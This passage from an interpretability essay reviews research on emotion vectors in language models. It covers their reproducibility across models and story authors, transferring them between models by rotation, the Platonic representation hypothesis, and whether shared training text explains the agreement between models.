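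An older type of SAE, which penalises feature activity instead of fixing the number of active features, had almost no unstable features in GPT-2. But it explained 83 per cent of the variance in the model's activations, compared with 89 per cent for the type that fixes the number. A researcher can therefore get a more reproducible set of features by accepting that more of the model's activity will be left unexplained.

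### Valence and arousal in two more models

Difference of means has no random starting point, so its results vary mainly with the texts, the settings and the model. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, varied the texts and the model separately. They had two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, write nine stories for each of Anthropic's 171 emotions. They then extracted emotion vectors from both models using both sets of stories, and compared the first two principal components with human ratings at every layer:

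| Model | Author of the stories | Highest correlation with valence | Highest correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Valence appeared in all four combinations of model and stories, at about the strength reported for Claude. Arousal correlations were much higher in both models when Gemma had written the stories, so the difference can't come from each model processing its own writing best. Gemma's stories may describe racing hearts and exhaustion more distinctly. The two low correlations could even be due to chance, since each is the best result from dozens of layers.

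This makes Hollowell's arousal result for Gemma 2 27B harder to interpret, because Claude wrote all the stories in that replication. Arousal might have looked much weaker in the same model if a different author had written them.

The two models also differed in where valence appeared. In Apertus, the correlation was near zero in the first half of the layers and then rose sharply. In Gemma, it peaked within the first 40 per cent of the layers and, with Apertus's stories, was close to zero by layer 18 of 42. A researcher who measured Gemma two-thirds of the way through its layers, where Anthropic took most of its readings in Claude, could have concluded that Gemma hardly represents valence. But the arrangement of Gemma's emotion vectors stayed fairly similar from layer to layer, so the information probably remained but no longer lay along the first component.

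### Moving an emotion vector to another model

Similar maps don't guarantee that a direction has the same effect in two models. To test this, an experimenter has to translate a direction from one model's activation space into the other's. One way is to give both models the same inputs and find the rotation R that brings their activations as close together as possible:

minimise |X R − Y|²

Each row of X and Y holds the corresponding model's activations for one input. Fitting on inputs unrelated to emotion can't by itself create a match between emotion vectors.

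In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared emotion vectors between models that process both images and text. They extracted vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise from three sets of stories and four sets of images, including photographs of faces. Without a rotation to align the models, the vectors from Ministral 3 and Qwen3-VL had a cosine similarity of about zero. A rotation fitted to 3,000 general photographs raised it to 0.47 for vectors from one set of faces, and a rotation fitted to neutral faces raised it to 0.70.

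The rotated vectors also worked when added to a different model. Adding Qwen3-VL's own emotion vectors while it processed a face raised the typical probability of the matching emotion word about 140-fold (an increase of 4.96 in log-probability). Ministral's vectors, rotated using the general photographs, raised it about 28-fold (3.33). Without rotation, Ministral's vectors had essentially no selective effect. Vectors averaged across three models also worked in two versions of Gemma 3 that were not included in the average.

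This is the best evidence so far that structures for basic emotions play the same role in different models. It covers fear but not shame. A similar test for betrayal would have to use stories or scenes, since betrayal has no typical facial expression.

Xing and colleagues found that the choice of material made a bigger difference than the choice of model. When they used the same material in different models, the similarities between emotions had a median correlation of 0.95 across models. With different material in the same model, the median was 0.66. In one collection of faces, for example, disgust was closer to happiness and fear was closer to anger than in the others. The correlations are rough because six emotions form only 15 pairs. Within a single model, vectors for the same emotion from text and from images had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31, yet the text vectors steered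 the model's interpretation of faces about as well as the image vectors did. A low cosine similarity between two betrayal directions would therefore not prove that they affect the model differently.

### How settings can destroy agreement

In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jihoon Jeong used the same procedure to extract 21 emotion vectors from several model families. Among the five families with well-developed representations, the emotion maps were similar, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. Two models that behaved differently still had maps that correlated at 0.81. The Qwen model gave way easily on matters of fact but followed procedures inconsistently, while the Llama model did the opposite.

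Jeong then compared maps from the same model under different procedures:

| What changed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads emotional passages or writes its own | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Numerical precision of the model's calculations | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Eight settings for the stories the model writes | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The eight settings included the number of prompts and samples, the text length, the layer, the token where the reading was taken and the method of subtracting a baseline. Most papers would mention these only in an appendix, but changing all eight together left almost no agreement between two maps of the same model.

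These figures may exaggerate the problem. One version of the procedure used a single prompt and a single sample per emotion, so its map was probably too noisy to agree closely with any other. The other version used five prompts with ten samples each, but generated the text without randomness, so the ten samples for each prompt should have been identical. Jeong also changed all eight settings at once, so we don't know which ones matter. Repeating each procedure with fresh stories would show how well it agrees with itself, and the two procedures can't be expected to agree with each other better than that.

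Even so, disagreement between two studies is weak evidence that their models differ. An earlier study by Jeong, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), reported that Anthropic's averaging method doesn't arrange emotions by valence in small models. But it used only ten generated stories or three passages per emotion, compared with Anthropic's 1,200 stories, so the failure could be due to the small samples as easily as to the small models.

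### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks become more alike as they become more capable. Under their Platonic representation hypothesis, networks with different designs and training data, including image models and text models, are converging on the same statistical model of reality. If this is right and one capable model has an engram for betrayal, other capable models should have it too.

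Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that part of the evidence came from the way researchers measured similarity. Some common scores rise with the number of dimensions, even for unrelated activations. Larger models also have more layers, so a researcher who reports the best match between any two layers has more chances to find a high score. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that its activation for one picture might be paired with the other model's activation for an unrelated caption. They repeated this many times and rescaled the real score:

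corrected score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

where s is the real score and τ is a value that only 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. A raw score of 0.6 sounds impressive, but if τ is 0.5, the corrected score is only 0.2.

The correction greatly weakened the evidence for convergence in the overall arrangement. The correlation between one standard measure of this convergence and the models' language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correction hardly affected agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours, and the correlation of that agreement with ability stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the exact distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also favours shared relations over shared distances.

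Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, seem to report the opposite. They found that 16 language models agreed moderately about the distances between sentences overall (0.53) but very little about the distances between close neighbours (0.10). The two results are compatible, because two models can both place guilt and embarrassment near shame and still disagree about which is nearer. Gröger and colleagues also asked whether agreement grows with ability, while Wu and Khosla asked how much there is at each scale. (Correlations also tend to be lower within any narrow range of distances, so some of the drop is to be expected.)

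Wu and Khosla also changed the sentences for one model in each pair, to see which changes reduced its agreement with the other. Changes to logical scope, meaning which part of a sentence a word like "not" or "every" applies to, had by far the largest effect. Changes to who did what to whom had a much smaller effect, though Wu and Khosla averaged activations over all the words in a sentence, which probably hides some information about these roles. Betrayal depends on these roles, so good agreement between models on ordinary sentences is weak evidence that they represent betrayal in the same way.

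Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared models on 800 reasoning problems and found that networks with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so a high score needn't reflect anything the models learned. However, they used an uncorrected measure and fewer problems than the activations have dimensions, and Gröger and colleagues found inflated scores under those conditions. Their more telling result is that trained models were similar in the layers before information about the correctness of their answer appeared (0.875) and quite different afterwards (0.274), so models may process Marta's story alike and still use the result differently.

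### The concept or the training text?

Two models could represent betrayal similarly because most large models are trained on much of the same web text. Jeong lists two other possible explanations for similar emotion maps: the way English describes feelings, and the task of predicting human writing, which might produce roughly the same map whatever the training documents.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of the first explanation. The researchers studied small models, each trained on separate text in only one language. Pairs of models had an average similarity of 0.78 when given translations of the same sentences, and 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the sentences. An audit found at most 0.1 per cent English in the training text of the main non-English models, so the models can't have become alike by learning from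 the same English documents.

The researchers then fitted a rotation to translated sentences and used it to move facts between models. For example, they took the English model's activation for one country and put it in place of another country in a German prompt about capitals. In 85 per cent of cases, this made the first country's capital a more likely answer, compared with about 50 per cent for random activations and 98 per cent for activations from the German model itself. In four other languages the method also did better than chance. (An answer can become more likely without becoming the model's actual answer, so these figures don't mean that the German model named the new capital 85 per cent of the time.)

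Models can therefore agree without training on the same documents, but they may need texts about the same subjects. German and English texts both mention Paris as the capital of France, and some may be translations of the same books or news reports. English and German models were more alike (0.82) than Chinese and Arabic ones (0.64), and differences in grammar predicted how alike the models were better than anything else the researchers tested.

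*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) points more towards the statistics of the text as the source of agreement between models. Concepts related by topic clustered together reliably in three of the four models it studied, but true synonyms with different wording did so in only one. We would expect this if the models mostly learned which words occur together. Such models, like the FastText embeddings, could all represent trust and betrayal as related without representing what distinguishes them. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) argues that agreement between image models and language models can't come entirely from shared training data, but accepts that fully separating the effects of shared data from those of a shared world "remains an open question".

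Researchers studying emotions usually give every model the same stories, so the story author's writing habits affect all the vectors alike. Some of the agreement between models therefore comes from the stories and not from the models' training. The shared stories don't as easily explain why steering with Ministral's vectors worked in Qwen, because those vectors changed how Qwen interpreted new faces.

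The agreement between models probably reflects regularities in what people write about and how they write, rather than particular documents that several models were trained on. Those regularities would be enough for different models to form similar structures for fear. We don't know whether they are enough for betrayal or shame, because people's ideas of loyalty and disgrace vary between cultures.

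Researchers could use single-language models to test whether models form similar representations of betrayal without sharing training documents. They could extract a betrayal direction from an English model using stories by English writers, and another from a Japanese model using different stories by Japanese writers. They would then use translated sentences unrelated to betrayal to fit a rotation from the English model's representations to the Japanese model's, and compare the two directions. Suppose the rotated English direction picked out Japanese stories of betrayal better than directions for theft or anger did, and steering the Japanese model with it made characters react as if someone had betrayed them. Shared documents or shared test stories could not easily explain that result.
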